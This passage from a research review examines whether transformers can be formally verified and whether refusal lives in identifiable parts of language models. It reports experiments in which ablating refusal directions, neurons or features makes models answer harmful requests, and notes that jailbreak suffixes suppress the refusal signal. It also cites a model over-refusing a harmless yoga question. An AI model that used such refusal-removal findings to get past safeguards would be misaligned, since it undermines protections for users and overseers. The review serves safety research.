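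One proposal is to join proofs about single blocks, each consisting of one attention step and one MLP step. Each block gets an input box. The verifier computes a set that contains everything the block can output from that box, then checks that this set fits inside the next block's box. If it fits at every boundary, the separate bounds together prove a theorem about the whole model.

So far the sets don't fit. Ladner and Althoff tried the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 12 blocks, and report that their set at layer 6 is about five times too small. They had built it around the activations of sampled sentence variants, because a set carried from the input often becomes too loose to be useful. They leave possible fixes for future work. Enlarging the next block's input set would also enlarge its output set, which may move the problem to a later block. They could also spend more computation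 on tighter bounds or retrain a block to make it less sensitive.

Ladner and Althoff's proofs concern individual layers. Researchers often study a layer through a replacement network, a simpler network that imitates the layer or reconstructs its activations from features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff ran a layer and its replacement side by side and bounded the largest difference between them over a whole set of sentence variants. For layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical bound for a reconstruction of the residual stream was below 1, which is about as much as the synonyms can change the stream. The gap was larger in later layers. Loose bounds can't fully explain this, because direct attacks also found larger differences there.

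Retraining the layer 6 replacement with the verifier's bounds included in the training objective reduced the proved gap by about 90%. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the words changed. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

A contract written in terms of features may not cover every wording of a request. In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, the strongest features for a request describe cultivating a pathogen. After a small change of wording that keeps the request's meaning, the strongest features describe workplace culture. A contract of the form "if the pathogen feature is active, the model refuses" could be true and still not apply to the reworded request.

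### The size of transformer that verifiers can handle

Attention is harder to bound than an MLP because each attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens. A verifier usually has only a range for each score, and from these ranges it must compute the lowest value the head's weighted average can take.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this step exactly. Suppose three tokens have the values −1, 1 and 3, and each is weighted by the exponential of its score, which lies between 1 and 2. The method finds the lowest possible weighted average. Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the average steadily toward that token's value, so the average is lowest when every score is at one end of its range. That leaves eight combinations, but the lower-valued tokens should get the high scores, so the method only has to check where to place the cutoff between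 high and low. The four possible cutoffs give averages of 1, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, so the minimum is 0.5. For 128 tokens, the method checks 129 candidates instead of 2^128 combinations.

The improvement is large on easy problems. When the task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with each image cut into 16 patches that serve as tokens, the older CROWN method certified 20.3% of images against changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, and the new method certified 77.8%. With all ten digits and the same limit on changes, the share certified rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In a model with a complete attention and MLP block, trained on pictures of clothing, it rose from 5.6% to 14.0% for changes of up to 0.02. On synthetic problems, neither the new method nor an earlier one certified any case with 32 or more tokens.

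Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone. A tighter bound has to use information the ranges leave out, such as the fact that some scores always rise and fall together, or that a token's score is related to the value it contributes. The worst cases for different tokens may also require different inputs, in which case no single input produces them all. The largest models in these experiments had one block and 32 numbers per token.

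Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also obtained tighter bounds than earlier methods, and their advantage grows with network depth. This is expected if errors compound, because a small reduction in error at each layer then compounds too.

The annual verification competition gives a broader picture of the field. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe this year's rules and problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organizers posed 3,618 questions about 553 networks. Each question consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. Four groups of problems show the range:

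| Problem set | Task | Parameters | Effective number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classify sentences from embeddings | 4,000 | 30 |
| ViT | Classify images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Generate road images and judge them | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classify images without attention | 138 million | 150,000 |

The organizers set problems of these sizes, but a tool can fail or run out of time on any of them. Parameter counts alone can also be misleading. The cGAN networks, some of which contain attention, have up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers can vary. The transformers in the ViT set have far more inputs but at most 76,000 parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 100,000 times that many parameters.

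Developers used Claude Code to write most of vibecheck, the tool that came second, and built it in two months. AI can evidently help people write verifiers faster, though vibecheck uses the same general approach of bounds and case splitting as its competitors.

The competition also had to deal with rounding. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round at every step. The earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that depends on the tolerance no longer overrules a proof. Ladner and colleagues note that cases very close to the boundary can still give different results depending on how the computer runs the network. Each contract between layers would need a margin for rounding errors.

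Agarwal and colleagues propose translating the transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a number on each transition. Engineers know how to combine automata and analyze them in parts. The method rewrites the attention of a one-layer transformer as a running sum, then approximates the result with an automaton. However, it needs a table of the model's outputs for every pairing of a beginning and an ending of a text, up to some length for each. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, the table already has about 10^20 entries.

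### Turning an explanation into a shorter proof

Dividing a model by layer is arbitrary if the computation that matters runs through a few parts of many layers. Circuits are meant to follow that computation. If researchers know how a circuit produces the right answer, they might not need to check every input to prove that it does.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 17 million, so the researchers could run a model on all of them. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

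The researchers then worked out how the models find the largest number. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the largest number usually dominates. The order of the numbers has little effect, as does the direct path that carries the last number around the attention head.

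To turn this into a proof, they wrote a program C that takes a model's weights and computes a number. They then proved, by ordinary mathematics, that

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M, for every model M of this type.

Running C on a particular model's weights gives a guaranteed lower bound on that model's accuracy. The proof consists of the general theorem and a record of the run. Since the theorem is short, the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. If the weights don't behave as the explanation predicts, the proof is still valid, but C gives a lower number.

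The simplest C tries every input. A shorter one uses the fact that the output is a sum of separate paths, one of which goes through the attention head. Gross and colleagues proved that if a model is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on more complicated ones made from the same numbers. The simple inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This cuts the number of cases from about 64^4 to about 64^3. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation. For example, they replace the large table of attention scores with a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number, plus a bound on the remainder.

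| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with two related terms bounded separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A cruder approximation of the direct path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The proof in the second row works well. It is about four million times shorter than trying every input, and it loses less than five percentage points. The bounds quickly get worse in the rows below. The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% has the same cause as the loose box around two neurons. Two terms depend on the same input number, and bounding them separately allows that number to have two different values at once.

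Gross and colleagues call this type of proof a "pessimal ablation". When they set the effect of word order on attention to zero in an ordinary ablation, accuracy stayed at 99.9%. But a proof has to cover the most harmful values that the unexplained part could take, not just zero.

Worst-case bounds become much looser when there are several unexplained parts. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10, but the bound has to be 100 unless someone can prove that the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues found this problem inside a single attention head. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Its main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the table with that pattern causes little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and combined the worst cases, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger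 than the true error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. If they are right, better interpretability research won't remove the problem, because there is nothing more to explain. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, which might predict well but would not guarantee safety.

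The method can in principle handle safety properties, because it works for any precisely defined score, not just accuracy. For example, a model could score 1 for refusing a hazardous request and 0 for answering it. But the theorem only bounds the average score over a chosen distribution of inputs. An accuracy bound of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers among the 17 million inputs. The bound would have to reach 100% to protect against an attacker who looks for the failures.

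### What became of compact proofs

Later researchers have used compact proofs to judge explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams that studied the same mathematical task and reached incompatible accounts of how the network solved it, though both accounts had looked valid. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes a new account of such networks and turns it, along with earlier ones, into proofs about accuracy. The new account gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. Compact proofs are therefore a useful way to choose among explanations when ablation results fit several of them.

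The proofs still cover only small networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main obstacle to proofs about larger models is the difficulty of writing them, which researchers had done by hand. It explores whether researchers could instead derive a proof from a crosscoder, a type of replacement network that finds features across several layers. That work is unfinished, and one missing piece is the part of attention that determines what a head copies. Two years earlier, Gross and colleagues could not shorten the proof for the same part.

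Writing proofs by hand is probably the easier obstacle to remove. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to put their own proofs into Lean, a theorem prover. With enough automation, researchers could write compact proofs for many more circuits. But writing proofs faster only helps if there is a true statement to prove that is both short and strong, and accumulated errors may mean that no such statement exists for a large model.

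### Circuits that provably match the model

Researchers usually find a circuit by switching off other parts of a network and checking that the output stays about the same on a set of examples. The circuit may still fail to match the network on an input between those examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verifiers to rule out such mismatches for image models.

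Their algorithms can guarantee that the circuit agrees with the full network on every input in a continuous region, such as a ball around a picture. They can also guarantee agreement when the activations outside the circuit vary over a continuous range, so the result doesn't depend on one particular way of switching those parts off. Finally, they can guarantee minimality, which in its simplest form means that removing any one of the circuit's remaining components would break the agreement. In the experiments, these circuits were substantially more robust than those from standard methods.

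This type of agreement could let someone prove that the small circuit is safe and transfer the result to the large model. Suppose the circuit's output differs from the model's by at most δ everywhere in a region and stays more than δ above the threshold below which a violation occurs. Then the model's output also stays above the threshold in that region.

To prove that the circuit agrees with the full network, the verifier has to compare the two over the whole region, so this method doesn't help when the full network is too large to verify. Once agreement is proved, using the circuit can reduce the computation needed for further proofs about the same region. There may also be more than one minimal circuit. If two components do the same job and either is sufficient, each belongs to a different minimal circuit, and a proof about one circuit gives no information about the other.

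### A test for whether a network comes apart

All of these methods start from a proposed division of the network and try to prove something with it. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) examines how to tell whether a network can be divided at all. Its definition of a divisible network applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes.

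Each class has its own component, which is a copy of the original network with half of its units switched off and the remaining weights unchanged. Training determines which half to keep. Each component scores how well an input fits its class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

The division counts as successful if it meets two conditions. The first is that the combined components agree with the original network near the decision boundaries, where a small change of input can change the class. Lee and colleagues approximate this region with the 20% of inputs for which the original network's two highest scores are closest, and allow disagreement on at most 10% of them. The second condition is that the components differ from one another and are smaller than the original, which prevents a set of identical copies from passing. For any two components, the units they share may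 make up at most half of the units that either one uses, and each component must leave out at least 30% of the network.

For language, they tested a small version of BERT on sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia-14) and news stories into four (AG News). They also compared their learned selection with standard pruning methods, which remove the parts of a network that seem least important.

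| Task | How the parts were chosen | Disagreement (limit 0.10) | Largest overlap (limit 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | Learned for each class | 0.052 | 0.36 |
| AG News | Learned for each class | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda pruning, individual weights | 0.0097 | 0.99 |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda pruning, whole units | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| DBPedia-14 | Pruning by mutual information | 0.35 | 0.87 |

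Only the first row passes. The method with the lowest disagreement, 0.0097, kept almost exactly the same weights for all 14 classes, so it preserved the network's behavior by not decomposing the network at all. Judged on accuracy alone, it would have ranked as the best division.

The image classifiers failed in every configuration. Lee and colleagues tested ResNet-34, which has no attention, and DeiT-small, a transformer, on ten classes of small images. Components that were different enough from each other disagreed with the original model too often, and those that agreed with it overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers store information about each class in fairly separate places, while image models spread it across shared features.

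That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The same BERT model passed on one language task and failed on the other, so the contrast between language and vision depends on a single success. The successful components' overlap of 0.36 rules out identical copies, but it doesn't show that each component specializes in its class. If two components each keep a random half of the units, they share about a quarter of all units and use three quarters between them, which gives an overlap of one third. The successful components are therefore about as different as random halves would be.

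The guarantee is statistical. After a correction for sample size, the disagreement on DBPedia-14 is at most 0.064 with 95% confidence. Like the bounds from sampled prompts, this holds for inputs drawn from the tested distribution. It also covers inputs with close scores, which are only a proxy for inputs near a boundary. Disagreement varied widely between classes, which the average doesn't show. The best component disagreed with the original on 1.7% of inputs with close scores and the worst on 51%, though the final vote corrected many of the errors. If the worst component were the one that recognizes hazardous requests, an overall disagreement of 5% would give little assurance of safety.

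A successful division could still help with a proof. For a given region of inputs, someone could prove that one component's score always stays above some number and that the other 13 scores always stay below it. Together these proofs would establish the winning class, and each would involve a network about half the size of the original. The result would hold for the combined components, not the original network, so the developer would have to deploy the components instead. Running all 14 would take roughly seven times the computation. Lee and colleagues leave the connection to verification for future work. Applying their test to a model that writes text would also require a new definition, because such a model has no short list of classes from which to build the components.

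## Does refusal sit in an identifiable part of the model?

If real models had the two parts of the two-step model, one that recognizes hazardous requests and one that refuses them, a proof could focus on those parts instead of bounding every layer. Since 2024, researchers have looked for these parts by removing directions from activations, switching off neurons and copying weights between models. Most of the models they studied are open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest has 72 billion, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

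### One refusal direction, then many

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared how 13 open chat models process harmful and harmless instructions. They averaged each model's activations separately for the two sets and treated the differences between the averages as candidate directions. From the many candidates for each model, they kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal and little effect on other behavior.

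Arditi and colleagues then tested whether this direction causes refusals. When they removed it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions answered many of them. Adding it made models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. They conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

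Some of the paper's own results qualify the claim that this direction is necessary for refusal. In a test with 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 70B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 62.9% of them when it had no system prompt (a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's message). With Llama-2's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it gave harmful answers to only 4.4%, so something other than this direction kept the model from answering most of the requests.

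"Single" is also weaker than it sounds, because a method that picks one direction per model can't show that there are no others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many. They used an optimization to search for directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction must make refusal more likely, and removing it must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. They then looked for whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every vector

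r = λ1 b1 + λ2 b2 + … + λN bN, with every λi ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where b1 to bN are at right angles to one another. They found cones with up to five dimensions, in which every direction affects refusal in both ways.

Two directions, b1 and b2, can depend on each other even if they are at right angles. If a later layer computes b2 partly from b1, removing b1 early in the model also weakens b2 in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged across the layers. They found several refusal directions that meet this condition.

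This complicates the contract for the two-step model, which used one direction r and one threshold t. If two directions are strictly independent and removing either one makes the model answer a request it used to refuse, then neither direction alone, even at full strength, is enough to make the model refuse that request. A contract would need a condition on several directions together, and it could include only the directions that a search has found so far.

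Removing a direction can also affect more than refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Removing the direction obtained by averaging lowered the model's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing their optimized direction lowered it to 56.7. The direction obtained by averaging therefore carries something the model uses to answer ordinary questions correctly, and a more careful search reduced this overlap without eliminating it.

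The refusal direction that researchers find also depends on the examples they choose. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Directions for safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble directions for refusing requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet adding any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper explains this using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. The different kinds of refusal share a core set of features, and features specific to each kind shape the style of the reply.

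### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Harmful instructions differ from harmless ones both in their content and in that the model is about to refuse them. A direction found by comparing the two sets could represent either difference, or a mixture.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. According to Khindkar and Povarova's summary in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), models encode harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction and encode refusal at the tokens that follow, which the chat software inserts before every reply. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changes behavior differently from strengthening the refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, highlights the further finding that models still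 represent the request as harmful during some successful jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

This supports the two-step model in one respect, since recognition and refusal appear to be separate. But in these jailbreaks, part 1 recognizes that the request is harmful and part 2 still does not refuse it. A proof that the model always recognizes hazardous requests would not rule out this failure.

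### Copying weights from a safer model

Removing a part of a model can show that refusal depends on it. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) added parts instead. They used two pairs of models with the same architecture. In each pair, only one model had received safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They copied some of the safer model's weights into the less safe one and checked whether this transferred the refusals.

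The largest test used 100 harmful prompts that the safer model refused and the other model answered. Copying all the safer model's MLP weights into the other model made it refuse 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. The MLP weights matter more in this pair. But on at least 31 of the prompts, neither transplant produced a refusal, so refusing those required both kinds of weights at once or the few weights that neither transplant moved.

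Zong and colleagues next divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added the blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that increased refusals most. The block from layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered two model pairs and three sets of 30 prompts, but it never beat the next best block by more than one refusal. In one search it tied with four others, and in another no single block produced any refusals, so a tie-breaking rule chose it. On the 100-prompt set, the block alone produced 13 refusals and the next best produced 11. The evidence suggests that refusal is mildly concentrated in those layers and otherwise spread across the network.

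The blocks' effects on refusal also don't simply add together. On the 100-prompt set, refusals rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64 as the researchers added blocks, then fell to 61 with the seventh and last. In a test on the other model pair, adding the seventh of eight blocks cut refusals from 8 to 4 out of 30. Adding a block could make the hybrid less safe, even though every block came from the safer model. Because counting safe blocks is not enough, a composition rule needs a guarantee about each block that still holds when the others are present.

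Copying the MLP weights transferred unwanted refusals along with the useful ones. Zong and colleagues also collected 100 harmless prompts that the safer model wrongly refused and the other model answered. Copying all the MLP weights reproduced 33 of these refusals, compared with 2 for the attention weights. The MLP weights therefore carry something broader than a rule for refusing hazardous requests.

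### A circuit that refuses on its own

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal circuits in base models, which already refuse some harmful requests before any safety training. They searched for a small set of MLP neurons that would produce refusals when all other MLP neurons were off, and whose removal would make the model comply. The circuits they found make up less than 1% of each model.

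They tested the circuits on harmful requests from a collection they had not used in the search:

| Base model | Refusals by the whole model | Refusals with the circuit alone | Refusals with the circuit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 100% | 0% |

In a separate test, switching off the same number of random neurons increased harmful answers far less than switching off the circuit did, so the effect doesn't come from general damage to the model alone.

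The circuit's 100% refusal rate on new harmful requests is weaker support for a guarantee than it seems. The search rewarded the circuit for producing refusals and did not penalize it for refusing harmless requests, so a circuit that refuses everything would have done equally well. The result shows that these neurons can produce refusals, but not that they recognize harm.

The circuit is also not unique. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on the same model, pairs of the resulting circuits shared on average only 26% of the neurons that appeared in either one. That is still far more than the roughly 0.4% that two random selections of this size would share.

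They also followed the circuit in Llama-3-8B through the early stages of safety training. The overlap between consecutive circuits fell from 98% at the start to 78% later, and after several stages the circuit had about 60% overlap with the original. These figures may overstate how stable the circuit is, because each search started from the previous circuit, which favors similar results. A developer who had proved something about the original circuit would have to find the new one and prove it again.

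### The wording of a refusal

A model can refuse by saying that it can't help, warning that the request is illegal, or changing the subject. Some of the parts that researchers have found affect which of these the model does but have much less effect on whether it gives harmful help.

Khindkar and Povarova studied how Gemma-2-9B refuses two types of prompt: harmful requests and questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The model initially refused every test prompt of both types. Switching off 250 sparse autoencoder features linked to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests to 55% but left refusals of questions about itself at 100%. Switching off 250 features linked to self-reference cut refusals of those questions to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95%. Switching off random features had no such effect.

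These results suggest two separable mechanisms, though each percentage comes from at most 20 prompts. The separation also depends on the layer. Switching off the harmful-content features at layer 20 affected only harmful requests, but the same type of intervention at layer 31 affected both types of prompt.

The fall to 35% also partly reflects a change in wording, because the automatic check behind that figure looked for typical refusal phrases. When a language model classified the replies by content, most of the lost refusals turned out to be deflections, in which Gemma avoided the question without openly declining it. How much Gemma disclosed barely changed. In another test, the researchers added the harmful-content direction while Gemma was answering questions about itself. Gemma still refused at least 80% of the time, but the frequency of words about danger and harm rose about fourfold,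 from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens.

*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports an even clearer separation between the wording of a refusal and the decision to refuse. In Qwen3-4B, Liu, Li and Wu identified 50 neurons, out of about 350,000, that strongly influence whether a reply begins like a refusal. All 50 are in the last fifth of the network. Switching them off changed the form of the response on 80% of 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, but only three responses gave harmful help, all with disclaimers.

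The most common change, on 296 prompts, was from a standard refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. The model still gave these warnings after the researchers switched off 500 neurons. The 50 neurons therefore control how the model words a refusal, and its decision not to help depends on something else. A test that only searched for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have counted most of the warnings as lost refusals, wrongly suggesting that 50 neurons control the model's safety.

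A smaller test in the same paper fits poorly with this result. It used the 16 prompts with which Liu and colleagues had found the neurons. The model originally refused 14 of them, and they count 12 of those refusals as having turned into compliance. They don't reconcile the two results. The smaller test may have used a looser definition of compliance that included warnings with no opening refusal. The 520-prompt result is better evidence because it covers many more requests and separates warnings from actual help.

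Switching off the same 50 neurons sometimes made the model refuse more. On 7 of 17 prompts about suicide, its response changed from unclear to a refusal. When Liu and colleagues repeated their search with prompts on this subject, the neurons they found only partly overlapped with the general set and did not include its most important neuron. So even within one model, which neurons are involved in refusal depends on what the model is refusing.

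### Searching for the same part ten times

If a model has a safety part, a method for finding it should identify the same part when given different examples of harmful requests. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether four published methods do this. They ran each method with ten collections of harmful prompts, each covering several kinds of harm, to get ten sets of components. They then divided the number of components in all ten sets by the number in at least one, so a score of 1 means the sets are identical.

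They then repeated the calculation after removing every component the same method also selected for ordinary, harmless questions. The ranges below cover different models and, for the first two rows, different settings. SNIP and Wanda are two ways of scoring weights within one of the four methods.

| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap without general-ability parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Individual weights | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
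| Wanda | Individual weights | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR, on Llama-3-8B | Weights in a small add-on | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR, on Mistral-7B | Weights in a small add-on | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| SafeLayer | Whole layers | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |

The scores in the first column make the overlap look smaller than it is, because a component counts only if it appears in all ten answers. Suppose 80% of each answer is a core shared by all ten, and the other 20% appears in no other answer. Any two answers then have an overlap of 0.67, but all ten together have an overlap of only 0.29. A score near 0.3 is therefore compatible with a substantial common core.

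The second column is stronger evidence against a separate safety part. For SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B, removing the neurons that the method also selects for harmless questions reduced the overlap from 0.62 to 0.16. Suppose the ten answers contain 100 different neurons, and 62 of them appear in every answer. To bring the overlap down to 0.16, the removal must take out at least 55 of those 62, or nearly nine in ten. The neurons that the searches reliably find are therefore mostly used for reading a request and writing a reply.

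Those neurons still matter for safety, since a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. But a contract for a neuron that serves both purposes is harder to write, because it also has to cover the neuron's behavior on every harmless request. A developer who freezes such a neuron to preserve refusals also restricts what the model can learn.

Li and colleagues tried SafeLayer, a method meant to find a few consecutive layers where safety is concentrated, on four models and could not identify such layers in any of them. They conclude that either a well-defined safety region doesn't exist or current methods can't find it reliably, but their experiments cannot show which.

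The study compares each method with itself, because one can't directly compare a list of weights with a list of layers. The findings of different researchers do not seem to agree much either. The transplants point to layers 8 to 11 in networks with 28 or 32 layers, while the neurons in Qwen3-4B are near the end of the network. Liu and colleagues found that switching off neurons in Gemma-2-9B had no effect on refusal, but Khindkar and Povarova weakened refusals in the same model by switching off features. In the transplants, MLP weights accounted for most of the refusals. But when Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after its chat training, all the weight changes above their threshold were in attention. They also cite a study of Llama-2 in which switching off one attention head raised the success rate of attacks from 4% to 64%.

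These findings could all be correct, because the models differ and each experiment may have interrupted a different step in the process that leads to refusal. Middle layers could detect the harm, attention could carry that information to the end of the prompt, and late neurons could determine the wording. This account fits the results, but it is a guess, and nobody has traced all of these steps in a single model.

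### Safety and general ability

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, asked whether safety has its own subspace, meaning a set of directions that matter for safety and little else. For each of five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, they computed how safety training had changed the weights and identified the main directions of that change.

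Further training on harmful material interacted with these directions much as training on mathematics did, which suggests that the directions are not specific to safety. The researchers trained models on one or the other and kept only the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions. Compared with keeping the part along random directions, this made mathematical training more effective and harmful training more harmful. They also trained models on mathematics with some harmful examples mixed in. Removing the part of the weight change along the main directions made these models less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Any training seems to have a large effect along these directions.

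In a third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the weight changes from safety training, harmful training and useful training. The changes from safety training and harmful training were never the most similar pair, and were sometimes the least similar, although one might expect the two to change the same weights in opposite ways. They also found that activations for harmful and harmless prompts occupy overlapping subspaces.

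That last result is compatible with the refusal direction, which exists because harmful and harmless prompts produce different average activations. Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap measure compares the main directions along which two sets of data vary. Two sets of activations can vary in the same ways and still have different averages, just as two cities can have the same seasons while one is always five degrees warmer. A probe can then tell the two sets apart even though no subspace belongs to only one of them. The study rules out several natural candidates for a safety subspace but does not prove that none exists.

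In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) discuss accounts in which safety training changes a model's output without fully changing its internal representations. They treat these accounts as hypotheses about particular models and interventions.

### Redundant mechanisms and cleaner features

A defender of localization can reply that the low overlap comes from redundancy. If several sets of neurons can each produce a refusal, a search may return a different set each time, and all of them can be correct. The circuits Yu and colleagues found support this reply, because each works on its own and most of their neurons differ.

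However, when Yu and colleagues switched off just one of these circuits, refusals on a test collection fell below 1%. The other circuits did not take over the way an aircraft's backup systems would. This may be because the circuits share neurons, so switching off one circuit also removes those neurons from all the others. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shared neurons may serve basic language abilities. If so, the model's many possible refusal circuits have a common point of failure, which is again entangled with general ability.

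Another reply is that researchers have been looking at the wrong units. Individual neurons and weights often serve several concepts, so a search based on them will mix safety with other things. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) use sparse autoencoder features instead. They compared features for safe and unsafe examples in Gemma-2-2B. The two groups overlapped in the early layers and separated almost completely in layers 15 to 23 of 26. Strengthening the features linked to safety made replies to harmful prompts up to 32% less toxic, and weakening them had the opposite effect.

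Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about why features should work better. Suppose safety occupies a subspace with r dimensions. The difference between two averages is a single vector, so it finds one dimension and misses the other r − 1. By their measure, the error is exactly √(r − 1), and more data doesn't reduce it. With features, a good enough autoencoder can make the error arbitrarily small.

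The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Each concept must have its own feature with very little interference from others, and concepts unrelated to safety must be equally strong, on average, in safe and unsafe examples. Real examples also differ in subject, tone and length. The limit applies only to the simplest alternative to an autoencoder, which is taking one difference of averages in the original activations. It does not apply to every search of those activations, since Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones with several dimensions without using an autoencoder.

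The near-complete separation is also weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that safe and unsafe examples look different inside the model, which a probe could also show. The features the method selected include ones for data privacy, legal regulations and research ethics. These topics are plausibly related to safety, but it is unclear how such features would stop a model from answering a question about explosives. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that automatic feature descriptions can create an illusion of interpretability, and that their subspace shifts when the model is trained further.

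### What ablation leaves unproved

Suppose one of these searches had succeeded completely, and every method agreed on one small part whose removal stops all refusals in testing. This would establish the following:

For every tested prompt x, if the part is off, the model does not refuse x.

A guarantee needs a different statement:

For every hazardous prompt x, if the part is intact, the model refuses x.

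Even if a model can't refuse without a particular part, having that part doesn't guarantee that it will refuse every harmful request. Taking the battery out of a smoke alarm silences it, which shows that the alarm needs a battery, but not that an alarm with a battery will go off in every fire. More ablation experiments can't establish such a guarantee, because they all test what happens when the part is missing.

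Experiments that add a part come closer to the second statement, but their results vary widely. Adding the refusal direction made models refuse a range of harmless instructions, but the researchers chose how strongly to add it. When Khindkar and Povarova set 250 harmful-content features to their typical values on harmful prompts, Gemma-2-9B refused only 8 of 50 harmless questions. Copying all of a safer model's MLP weights reproduced 61 of 100 refusals. Only the isolated circuits reached 100%, with the rest of the MLP neurons switched off.

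Those circuits are the clearest example of how the second statement can fail. They are intact in the whole base models, yet the models refuse only 16% to 48% of the same harmful requests. A part that always refuses when run alone can therefore be intact in a model that answers most harmful requests, because the other neurons also influence the reply. This corresponds to the gap in the two-step model, which lacks a proof that no other route leads to a harmful answer.

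Even when the part's weights are intact, a prompt may fail to activate it. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, the attack that erase-and-check was designed to stop, suppress the propagation of the refusal direction. The prompt still contains the harmful request, but the signal that normally leads to a refusal is too weak. The contract for part 1 requires every hazardous prompt to push r above t. These prompts don't, so the contract is false for such a model and no method can prove it.

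## Does deception have a location inside the model?

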